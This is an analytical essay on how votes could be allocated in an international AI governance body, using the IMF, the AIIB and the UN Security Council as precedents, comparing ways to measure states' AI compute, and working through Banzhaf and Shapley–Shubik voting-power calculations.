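In October 2013, with the 2010 IMF reform stalled in Congress, China proposed a new development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The United States discouraged its allies from joining. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would apply anyway, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, while the United States and Japan stayed out. The timing does not prove that the stalled reform led China to propose the bank, since China also had money to lend and construction firms in need of work. But China could point to the delay as evidence that the existing institutions would not give it a larger role.

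The new bank's treaty sets aside 12 per cent of all votes as basic votes, more than double the IMF's percentage, and gives each founding member 600 extra votes. The remaining votes are proportional to members' shares in the bank's capital. The founders allocated these shares mainly by the size of members' economies and reserved about three quarters for the Asian region.

China took 297,804 of the 981,514 shares initially allocated to the founders, or 30.3 per cent. Share votes and founders' votes together make up 88 per cent of all votes, so the total is about 1,154,000. The other 12 per cent are basic votes, split equally among the 57 members, which gives each member 2,430. China thus had 297,804 share votes, 600 founder's votes and 2,430 basic votes, for a total of 300,834, or about 26.1 per cent of all votes.

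The most important decisions, such as amending the treaty or increasing the bank's capital, need the support of two thirds of the members, holding three quarters of the votes. Only China has more than the 25 per cent needed for a veto. It exceeds that threshold by about one percentage point, a slightly smaller margin than the American one at the IMF. India, the second-largest shareholder, began with about 7.5 per cent.

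New members can't easily remove China's blocking share. The treaty authorises a million shares, and the founders left fewer than 19,000 of them for later entrants. If newcomers took all of these, China would still have more than 25 per cent of the votes. The bank would have to create more shares to dilute China's vote further, and China could block that. China, which had objected to American control of the IMF, built an institution where it can protect its blocking share in the same way the United States can at the IMF.

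Many American allies accepted these terms. China was going to finance the bank in any case, and they would have had no vote in it unless they joined. The terms also gave China much less control than its money could have bought, since with 26 per cent of the votes it can block a major decision but can't pass one on its own.

### When weights lag behind the economy

Contribution-based votes are easiest to defend when they match contributions. At the IMF, they instead reflected an earlier bargain, and the members who gained from that bargain had to approve any new one. Despite regular reviews, by 2028 members will have gone 18 years without agreeing to realign voting shares.

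China has stayed in the IMF despite the lag. It created its alternative in development lending, where one would expect it based on Lipscy's argument about competition.

The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2018) discussed one possible compromise, called dilution limits, which would cap how much quota share any member can lose in each review. A cap reassures the members who stand to lose share, but it can make the adjustment very slow. If no member's quota share could move by more than one percentage point every five years, the United States would lose its veto after two reviews, while China would need more than forty years to reach its present calculated share, which would be out of date by then.

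The founders of a new institution could instead have the voting weights adjust automatically, with no vote. This would keep the weights current, but a leading state could refuse to join because it might one day lose its blocking share. The founders could give that state a written veto, so that it had less reason to resist changes in the weights. Votes could then follow the economy, though the state might keep its veto after losing the power that had justified it.

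## Compute as a basis for votes

The IMF can base votes on contributions because each government pays its own quota in money, and everyone agrees on what the money is worth. An AI body that gave votes for compute would first have to decide which chips to count and which state to credit with them.

Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. A Taiwanese factory made the chips with Dutch machines. Malaysia could claim the votes for the data centre's compute because the chips are on its territory, the United States because its company owns them, and China because its developer uses them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could argue that the chips would not exist without them.

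### Chips on a state's territory

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18 per cent everywhere else. The figures date from 27 October 2026 and rest largely on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share is still growing, and reached 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data.

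These shares depend on the unit. China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number, but its average chip delivers only about half as much compute as the average chip elsewhere, so allocating votes by chip count rather than compute would nearly double its weight. Epoch usually measures compute in "H100-equivalents", based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second relative to Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. This measure leaves out memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes both, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Founders would probably argue over the unit much as IMF members argue over the variables in the quota formula.

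Smuggling makes the Chinese figure especially uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. A government now has good reason to hide smuggled chips, but if chips brought votes, it would have a reason to declare them and perhaps to claim some it doesn't have.

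The largest sites would be the easiest to inspect, but they hold only a minority of the chips. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reported that the 60 or so largest data centres, including some still under construction in July 2026, had capacity equal to about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of them were in China.

### Chips a state's firms own or use

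Counting compute by ownership credits it to the home countries of the big technology companies instead of the countries that host it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The total American share is higher because other American firms also own compute. The United States ranks first and China second by both location and ownership, but the order of the states below them could depend on which measure is used. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguished 137 activities in the AI supply chain and found that Swiss companies took part in nine, though only one took place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies took part in one, while four took place in Vietnam.

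The use of compute is much harder to attribute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of the largest supercomputers remotely. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. US export controls generally allowed this in April 2026, when Epoch AI excluded rented chips from its smuggling estimates.

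A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips, in a single data centre or several that operate as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after it has bought the chips. Data centres that already served one above the threshold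 have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

In the Malaysian example, the Chinese developer could lose its access on that date without any chip moving or changing owner. China's share by use would fall, while Malaysia's share by location and the American share by ownership would stay the same. If votes followed use, the US government could reduce China's vote by refusing licences. The loss of access could also be serious for the developer. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely.

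An AI body would also struggle to measure compute use on its own. It could ask cloud companies for their billing records, but these do not cover chips that a developer runs on its own premises. Meters built into the chips would be more reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

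### Control of chip production

Taiwan would be at or near the top of this ranking, though it is not near the top of the others. Almost all AI compute comes from a single Taiwanese chip manufacturer, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That manufacturer depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean firms produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply equipment and specialised chemicals. China is weak in advanced chips. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. But China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

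There is no obvious way to turn these positions into percentages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain. Suppose that production needs American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese chemicals, and that nobody can replace any of them. Under the Shapley value, each state gets 20 per cent, whatever its sales, because each completes the chain in one fifth of the possible joining orders. If the American firm Micron could replace all the Korean memory, South Korea would get nothing and the other four would get 25 per cent each. South Korea's share of the votes would thus depend on a technical judgement about substitutes.

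Taiwan, the most important chip producer, might not have a seat because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would oppose its membership.

| What counts | United States | China | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | First, 72% | Second, about 10% | Hosts of foreign-owned data centres |
| Chips its firms own | First, over 71% | Second, excluding smuggled chips | Home states of cloud companies |
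| Chips its firms can use | Probably first | Probably second, with a share that depends on US licences | States whose firms rent abroad |
| Control of production | One of several indispensable states | Weak in chips, strong in raw materials | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan |

### Private chips and public votes

Unlike an IMF quota, most compute does not belong to the government that would claim votes for it. Epoch's total for China covers companies based there and does not imply state ownership. Liu and Turobov warn that the location of a company's headquarters or a factory does not establish government control.

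Ownership can be unclear. Developers and outside investors jointly own some data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns these to companies without strict legal criteria. That is reasonable for research, but governments would contest it if votes depended on it. Ownership is also concentrated. The five largest American owners each hold, on average, about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. If one of them moved its headquarters abroad, the move could shift more voting weight than China's entire share when compute is counted by location.

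Governments have some power over private chips. The November rule, for example, lets the United States restrict the use of chips that its companies neither host nor own. Founders could therefore count only the compute for which a government had accepted a legal duty, such as opening it to inspectors or lending it to a joint project. A government that couldn't get the duty through its legislature would get no votes for that compute. This would also settle the dispute over the Malaysian data centre, since the votes would go to whichever government had accepted the duty.

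### Votes as a reason to build

Suppose votes are proportional to compute, and A has 70 units, B has 10 and the other members have 20 between them. If B builds 10 more units, its share of the votes rises from 10 to 18 per cent and A's falls from 70 to 64. A must then build 23 units to get back to 70 per cent. The members now have 133 units instead of 100, but A has the same share of the votes as it did at the start. The other members' share has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent, although they still have 20 units.

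A member that stopped adding compute would also lose voting share. If a member with 10 per cent of the compute stopped building while all the others expanded 2.6-fold, the growth rate that Epoch reports for the past year, its share would fall to 4 per cent after a year. Under an agreement to restrain AI, the members that showed the most restraint would then lose votes.

Companies build data centres for profit, so votes might add little to their incentive to build in the United States. Votes could matter more to governments that decide where to subsidise construction. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the trade in computing services across 85 countries and found that production costs differed by only 12 to 20 per cent, because most of the cost is hardware, which has a world price. A modest subsidy might therefore attract a data centre, and its votes, to a country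 that customers trusted. It would probably not be enough if customers doubted the country's regulation or its protection of their data.

Founders could avoid rewarding new construction by fixing the weights as of a date before the negotiations began, but the weights would then become outdated, as they have at the IMF. Founders could also count compute only up to the limit the agreement sets, so that chips beyond it earned no votes.

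### Compute and capability

Regulators often use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, because they may not learn of its abilities until after training. Ansari adds that authorities can detect compute, deny access to it and count it, which is harder with data or algorithms. When Belfield wrote in 2024, 10^26 operations was emerging as the standard threshold for closer scrutiny of a training run.

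That threshold has become a poor indicator of capability. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were more capable than any before them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

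The small gap between American and Chinese models also shows the limits of compute as a measure. China hosts about one seventh as much compute as the United States. Yet in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, including in states with few chips. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

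Better algorithms can make up for a large shortage of chips fairly quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with one seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's present results in about 13 months without any new chips. The actual lag is shorter, perhaps partly because renting and smuggling give Chinese developers more compute than the national figure suggests. National totals are also a poor guide to the compute behind any one model because, as Epoch AI points out, much of the world's AI compute goes to organizations other than the top developers.

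Votes based on compute would therefore understate China's importance to an agreement about the most dangerous models. They would better reflect how many people or AI agents a country's systems could serve, because every additional user takes up computing time.

### What members contribute

The case for basing votes on compute also depends on what the body needs from its members. A joint laboratory needs money, chips and engineers. It uses up what members give it, so the largest contributors have a good claim to more votes on its budget and on the use of its computers, much as they do at a development bank. Founders could value chips at their rental price and update that value as the chips aged, so that a state could not keep a large vote by contributing obsolete hardware. But contributing to a laboratory is a poor reason to let a state decide alone whether to release a dangerous model, because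 the harm could fall on states that contributed nothing.

An inspectorate needs access to data centres and people who understand them. The United States would have to open far more sites than any other member and would risk exposing its companies' trade secrets. That supports giving it a strong say in how inspectors work and protect what they learn, but not control over their findings. If votes were allocated by the location of compute, the United States would have 72 per cent and could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, which would let it overturn any finding against itself. Expertise is a better argument for a share of the technical posts than for votes. Chip-producing states could contribute sales records, which inspectors could use to work out how many chips exist and who bought them.

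The state with the most compute would give up the most under a limit on AI development, and the limit would achieve little without its participation, so it has a strong claim to block a stricter limit. It has a much weaker claim to impose a stricter limit on others or to lift the limit alone. The restraint behind these claims is hard to measure because it is the difference between what a state does and what it would otherwise have done. A government could exaggerate its restraint by announcing data centres it never meant to build.

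States with few chips also contribute restraint, since a limit could fail if one of them hosted the training that others had given up. Chip-producing states can refuse to supply a state that breaks the limit. If control should follow a member's importance to the institution, as the reasoning behind V2 suggests, the Netherlands could have a stronger claim than a country with many more data centres.

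## When a share of votes becomes power

A member's control over decisions depends on its share of the votes, the threshold for a decision and how the other votes are divided. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) begins with a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members have a majority together and none has one alone, so the member with 15 per cent has as much control as the member with 48.

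The European Economic Community made a worse mistake in 1958. In its Council of Ministers, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could tip the balance only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) points out that Luxembourg's vote could not affect any outcome until 1973, when new members joined and the weights changed. Luxembourg's share of the votes then fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its power rose because its vote could now sometimes decide the outcome.

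### Counting decisive votes

A winning coalition is any group of members with enough combined votes to pass a proposal, whether or not they have agreed to act together. A member's vote is decisive if the proposal passes with it and fails without it. A blocking minority is a group that can stop a proposal by voting against it, because the remaining members don't have enough votes to reach the threshold.

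The Banzhaf index counts decisive votes. In a body with n members, the other n − 1 can divide between yes and no in 2^(n−1) ways, and the absolute form of the index is the proportion of these in which the member's vote is decisive:

Absolute Banzhaf index = number of decisive votes ÷ 2^(n−1)

Analysts often divide each member's count by the total for all members instead, so that the results add up to 100 per cent. Each result is that member's Banzhaf share.

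The Shapley–Shubik index applies the Shapley value, described earlier for states joining an agreement, to votes. It supposes that members come out in favour of a proposal one at a time, in random order, and gives the credit to the member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. As a formula:

Shapley–Shubik index = the sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!, taken over every losing group that wins once the member joins it

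Here s is the size of the group before the member joins, n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and 0! equals 1.

If the members of Napel's council are X, Y and Z and the threshold is 60 per cent, the winning coalitions are X and Y (85 per cent), X and Z (63 per cent), and all three. X is decisive in all three coalitions, while Y and Z are each decisive only when paired with X. Of the five decisive votes, X has three and Y and Z have one each, so their Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. For the Shapley–Shubik index, X turns a losing group into a winning one by joining Y alone, Z alone, or both. The formula gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/6 = 4/6 for X and 1/6 each for Y and Z.

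| Threshold | Winning coalitions | Banzhaf shares (X, Y, Z) | Shapley–Shubik (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | XY, XZ, YZ, XYZ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 60 per cent | XY, XZ, XYZ | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Two thirds | XY, XYZ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

At two thirds, X and Z together fall just short, so Z's 15 per cent of the votes is worth nothing.

The two indices usually rank members in the same order but rest on different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover describe the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence over whether a proposal passes, and the Shapley–Shubik index as an estimate of a member's share of a prize that the winners divide. They agree with the sociologist James Coleman, who objected in 1971 that most votes decide whether to take some action, not how to divide a prize. Napel instead recommends choosing the index by the type of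 decision. The Banzhaf index suits proposals that come from outside and that members can only accept or reject, such as an inspector's finding. The Shapley–Shubik index suits proposals that members shape themselves along a scale, such as how strict a limit on AI training should be.

### An AI body with five members

Suppose five states, A to E, have 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 per cent of the compute in an AI body, and their votes are proportional to it. A can pass anything alone at any threshold up to 75 per cent. The other four can't pass anything without A, because they have only 25 per cent between them.

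Higher thresholds make A find partners, but they don't spread power evenly. At 80 per cent, A needs five more points, which it can get from B, from C, or from D and E together. B then has no more power than C, though it has three times the votes. At 90 per cent, A needs B and nobody else, so C, D and E have no power at all.

The founders could instead narrow the gaps by making votes proportional to the square root of compute. This is a much stronger version of the IMF's compression factor, with an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.95. The square roots are about 8.66, 3.87, 2.24, 1.73 and 1.41, which add up to 17.92. The vote shares are then 48.3, 21.6, 12.5, 9.7 and 7.9 per cent, so A falls just short of a majority.

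| Coalition | Share of votes | Simple majority | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 48.3% | Fails | Fails |
| A, E | 56.2% | Passes | Fails |
| A, D | 58.0% | Passes | Fails |
| A, C | 60.8% | Passes | Fails |
| A, D, E | 65.9% | Passes | Fails |
| A, C, E | 68.7% | Passes | Passes |
| A, B | 70.0% | Passes | Passes |
| A, C, D | 70.5% | Passes | Passes |
| B, C, D | 43.8% | Fails | Fails |
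| B, C, D, E | 51.7% | Passes | Fails |

Any group that contains a winning coalition also wins, and no other group without A has more than 43.8 per cent. This gives 16 winning coalitions under simple majority and 11 under the two-thirds rule.

Under simple majority, A needs just one partner, and the others can defeat it only by uniting. The other four can vote in 16 ways, and A is decisive in the 14 where they are not unanimous. B is decisive twice, once when it alone joins A and once when it joins the other three against A. The same is true of C, D and E, so B is decisive no more often than E despite having almost three times as many votes.

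Under the two-thirds rule, A is decisive in all 11 winning coalitions. B is decisive in five: with A alone, with A and any one of the others, and with A, D and E. C is decisive in three. D is decisive only in the coalition of A, C and D, and E only in the coalition of A, C and E.

| Member | Share of votes | Decisive votes, simple majority | Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik | Decisive votes, two thirds | Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik |
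|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.3% | 14 | 63.6% | 60.0% | 11 | 52.4% | 61.7% |
| B | 21.6% | 2 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 5 | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| C | 12.5% | 2 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 3 | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| D | 9.7% | 2 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 1 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| E | 7.9% | 2 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 1 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Total | 100% | 22 | 100% | 100% | 21 | 100% | 100% |

B gains most from the higher threshold, while D and E lose half of their decisive votes. A's result is harder to interpret because it gains a veto but its Banzhaf share falls. Felsenthal and Machover warn against comparing Banzhaf shares across rules, since the shares always add up to 100 per cent and so hide changes in how often members are decisive. They recommend Coleman's more detailed measures, which separate the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. A member's power to prevent action is the proportion of winning coalitions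 that would fail without it. Its power to initiate action is the proportion of losing coalitions that would win if it joined.

Under simple majority, A scores 14 out of 16 (88 per cent) on both measures. Under the two-thirds rule, its power to prevent rises to 100 per cent and its power to initiate falls to 11 out of 21 (52 per cent). The change would help A if it mainly wanted to avoid limits on its own AI development, but hurt it if it wanted to impose limits on others.

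A could do better still with a threshold of 55 per cent. The other four would no longer have enough votes to overrule it, and it could still pass any proposal with any single partner. Its Banzhaf share would be 15 out of 19, or 79 per cent. In this body, raising the threshold by a few points would give A a veto without reducing its power to initiate, yet founders may treat such a change as a technical detail and spend their time arguing about weights.

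### Penrose's square root

Square-root weights have a respectable history outside compute. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose asked how much power each state's representative in an international assembly should have if every citizen of every state is to have equal influence. He measured power in the same way as the absolute Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who reinvented it in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, call the field's history one of "misreinvention".

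In Penrose's argument, citizens first vote within their own state, and a representative then casts the state's vote for the winning side. A citizen is decisive at home only if all the others split evenly. If each of N citizens votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, the chance of an even split is about √(2 ÷ πN). With a million voters it is about 1 in 1,250, and with 100 million about 1 in 12,500. The larger state has a hundred times as many people, but each citizen is about a tenth as likely to be decisive. To make up for this, its representative needs ten times as much power in the assembly.

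The square-root rule applies to power, and allocating votes by square root does not automatically distribute power in the same proportions. In the five-member body under simple majority, A has 2.2 times B's votes but seven times B's power. With a two-thirds threshold, power follows votes much more closely, at least for the three largest members. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* found a threshold for the European Union's Council at which each state's power would almost equal its share of the votes. Experts have mostly proposed thresholds between 60 and 74 per cent for square-root systems, according to *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*.

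The square-root rule treats citizens' votes as independent coin tosses, but citizens of one country read the same news and live under the same government, so their opinions tend to move together. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) notes that if all of a country's citizens voted the same way, each citizen's power would be inversely proportional to the country's population, and the country's fair power would be proportional to its population. Kirsch (2013), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, generalised the rule for states whose citizens' votes are correlated. A state's fair weight follows the expected margin between the two sides among its citizens, which grows with the square root of population only if citizens vote independently.

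Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. Large electorates produced close results less often than the assumption implies, and a voter's chance of being decisive was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate. On their evidence, weights proportional to population are basically fair. Supporters of the square root rule reply that a constitution has to serve for decades and should not build in today's patterns of opinion. That is a defensible moral choice, but founders who make it can't also claim that the rule describes how people vote.

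None of this justifies taking the square root of compute, because Penrose's argument is about people. Applying it as he intended would leave the United States worse off than almost any other formula under discussion. India and China each have about four times its population, so each would be entitled to about twice its power. Founders could still choose the square root of compute because it falls between proportional and equal votes, but they would have to defend it as a negotiated compromise.

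### Reaching decisions and being outvoted

A higher voting threshold protects members from decisions they oppose but leads to fewer decisions. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the rules in use and find all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They blame the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. Forethought quotes their account of the trade-off: as the threshold rises, decision costs rise because more states must agree, and exploitation costs fall because fewer states can be outvoted.

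The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had made a similar argument about constitutions in 1962. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* restates it as two curves. One shows the losses that a decision imposes on people who oppose it, which are high if one person can decide alone and fall to zero under unanimity. The other shows the time and effort of negotiating, which are lowest with a single decision-maker and grow, perhaps at an increasing rate, as more people have to consent. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two.

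The five-member body with square-root votes roughly illustrates both. In the table, each member votes yes or no by coin toss, and a member is outvoted if it votes no and the proposal passes.

| Threshold | Proposals that pass | A outvoted | B outvoted | E outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50% | 3% | 22% | 22% |
| Two thirds | 34% | 0% | 9% | 16% |
| 85 per cent | 13% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
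| Unanimity | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A has a veto at a two-thirds threshold and has no reason to want a higher one, which would only give vetoes to others. B gains a veto once the threshold passes 78.4 per cent, the combined share of the other four. E gains one only at or very near unanimity. Members would therefore disagree about the threshold even if they all equally disliked being outvoted.

They would also disagree because being outvoted hurts some states more than others. A binding cap on training would hurt A badly and E hardly at all. In Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes predict that groups of similar states will accept lower thresholds, since the majority is less likely to want something that badly hurts the rest. Members of an AI body with unequal compute would not be similar in this way. They could still vary the threshold by decision, with a low one for circulating a warning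 about a dangerous model, where delay is harmful, and a high one for a permanent limit.

The calculation so far assumes that a member who loses a vote obeys the result. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, drop that assumption, because no outside authority can force a sovereign state to comply. In their model, a voting rule works only if members find it worthwhile to go along with decisions they opposed, and unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of conditions. In the AI body, the 3 per cent risk A runs under simple majority may therefore not protect the other four. If they outvoted A to limit its training and A ignored the result, the limit would have no effect. They would have lost little by giving A a veto on that decision, but they would lose much more if the veto covered matters where they could act without A, such as the safety standards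 for models used in their own hospitals.

Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting as a theoretical solution. Members would buy votes on each proposal at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote would cost 1 unit, two would cost 4 and three would cost 9. A state that cared intensely about a proposal could outvote several that barely cared, but each extra vote would cost it more than the last. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon. Members of an AI body would also have to agree on the currency. Buying votes with money would again favour rich states, while an equal allowance of voting credits would give the leading power the same voting budget as every other member, though it could save its credits for the proposals that mattered most to it.

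### The objection that states don't toss coins

Critics of power indices argue that states don't vote at random, so an index that treats every combination of votes as equally likely can't describe their influence. Governments have allies and rivals, and they negotiate a proposal before they vote on it. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this case against applying the indices to the European Union, where the Commission drafts proposals and the Parliament can amend them.

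Alliances can overturn the results for the five-member body. If B, C, D and E always voted together under simple majority, their combined 51.7 per cent of the votes would decide every vote, and A's power would fall from 63.6 per cent to zero. If A and C always voted together, they would have 60.8 per cent of the votes and the other three would be powerless. Under the two-thirds rule, A and a united group of the other four would each need the other's consent. A government that remembered being outvoted at UNESCO would want to check whether the other members could outvote it together before it accepted a simple majority.

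Treating votes as coin tosses is even more misleading in large bodies. If one member held 30 per cent of the votes and 70 others held 1 per cent each, coin tosses would nearly always split the others close to evenly, and the large member would decide more than 99.9 per cent of simple-majority votes. In practice, 51 of the small members could organise to outvote it. Coin tossing also implies that a body of 190 equal members with a two-thirds rule would pass fewer than one proposal in 100,000. But real organisations of that size regularly adopt resolutions, because diplomats look for terms that most members can support before calling a vote.

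Felsenthal and Machover accept that the indices measure only the part of states' influence that the rules alone confer, which is what a treaty can distribute, and not their actual influence on known issues. They compare this to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful in court. They also argue that, because founders have to write rules for issues and alliances they can't foresee, treating all combinations as equally likely is the best estimate available. Leech (2003), in *The utility of the voting power approach*, likewise separates indices of formal power from measures of power in practice, and argues that whether random voting is a useful assumption depends on which of the two is needed.

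There is some evidence that the formal indices are still informative. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people holding different blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms, mostly by trading support. Two standard indices reflected how much power the participants' votes gave them, whereas vote shares did not. However, the experimenters had deliberately removed most other political forces, so the result provides little evidence about bodies with strong alliances. Napel and Mika Widgrén modelled strategic behaviour by the European Union's Commission, Parliament and Council, and Napel reports that the standard indices were rather good first approximations.

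The method can also account for alliances. *Voting power and voting blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2006) calculates how the power of individual members in a hypothetical body of 100 changes as blocs form and grow. Founders of an AI body could do the same for the alliances they consider likely, such as the United States voting with its main chip suppliers, or developing countries voting together. If a rule gave every member some power when all voted independently, but left several with none under a likely alliance, founders would find it hard to persuade those members' legislatures to accept it.

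## Vetoes and permanent seats: the UN Security Council

Each of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council has one vote, but the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each block a decision alone. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The UN Charter names the five permanent members, so their vetoes don't depend on how much they contribute. An AI treaty that gave vetoes to today's leading powers by name would likewise let them keep those vetoes even if their contributions changed.

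### Nine votes and no permanent member against

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, the Security Council needs nine votes from any members to make a procedural decision. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

A substantive proposal can therefore fail because of a veto or because it gets too few votes, and both happened in the Council on 30 October 2026. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that Russia vetoed an American draft supporting Morocco's claim to the territory. The Council then voted on a Russian draft to keep the UN's peacekeeping mission there for another year. Only three members supported it and eleven abstained, so it fell six votes short and the United States did not need to use its veto.

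A permanent member can abstain and let a decision pass, although the phrase "concurring votes" suggests that all five must vote in favour. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a record of the Council's early practice, counts 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained. Some elected members doubted that these were legal, but all five permanent members accepted the practice. The Council came to treat absence in the same way. In 1950 it passed its resolutions on the Korean War without the Soviet Union, which was boycotting meetings over who should represent China. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) notes that the International Court of Justice called this reading of Article 27 "generally accepted" in 1971. The practice makes the veto less obstructive, because a government can tolerate a decision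 without endorsing it.

The Charter does not define procedural matters. The Council has treated decisions on its agenda, adjournments and invitations to speak as procedural, but not decisions to investigate. The governments that sponsored the Charter argued in 1945 that an investigation might begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, so the veto should apply from that point on. They said it should also apply to any vote on whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could then use a double veto, first to stop the Council from classifying a proposal as procedural and then to defeat the proposal itself.

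In 1948 eight of the eleven members voted to treat a plan for a fact-finding body on Czechoslovakia as procedural. One permanent member voted against, and the Council's president ruled that the veto applied. In 1950 the Chinese government in Taiwan tried the same tactic to keep the People's Republic of China out of a debate. This time the president ruled against it, and no member voted to overturn the ruling. The double veto depended partly on who was president. James reports that there has been no vote of this kind since 1959.

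Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on proposals for peaceful settlement. A permanent member may therefore vote on sanctions or military action against itself.

### The bargain of 1944 and 1945

The League of Nations had given every member a veto, which meant up to 15 vetoes in its Council and 58 in its Assembly. The UN's planners wanted far fewer vetoes and a Council that could use force. The permanent members' chiefs of staff were to direct the Council's military operations, and they could hardly conduct a war against one of their own governments.

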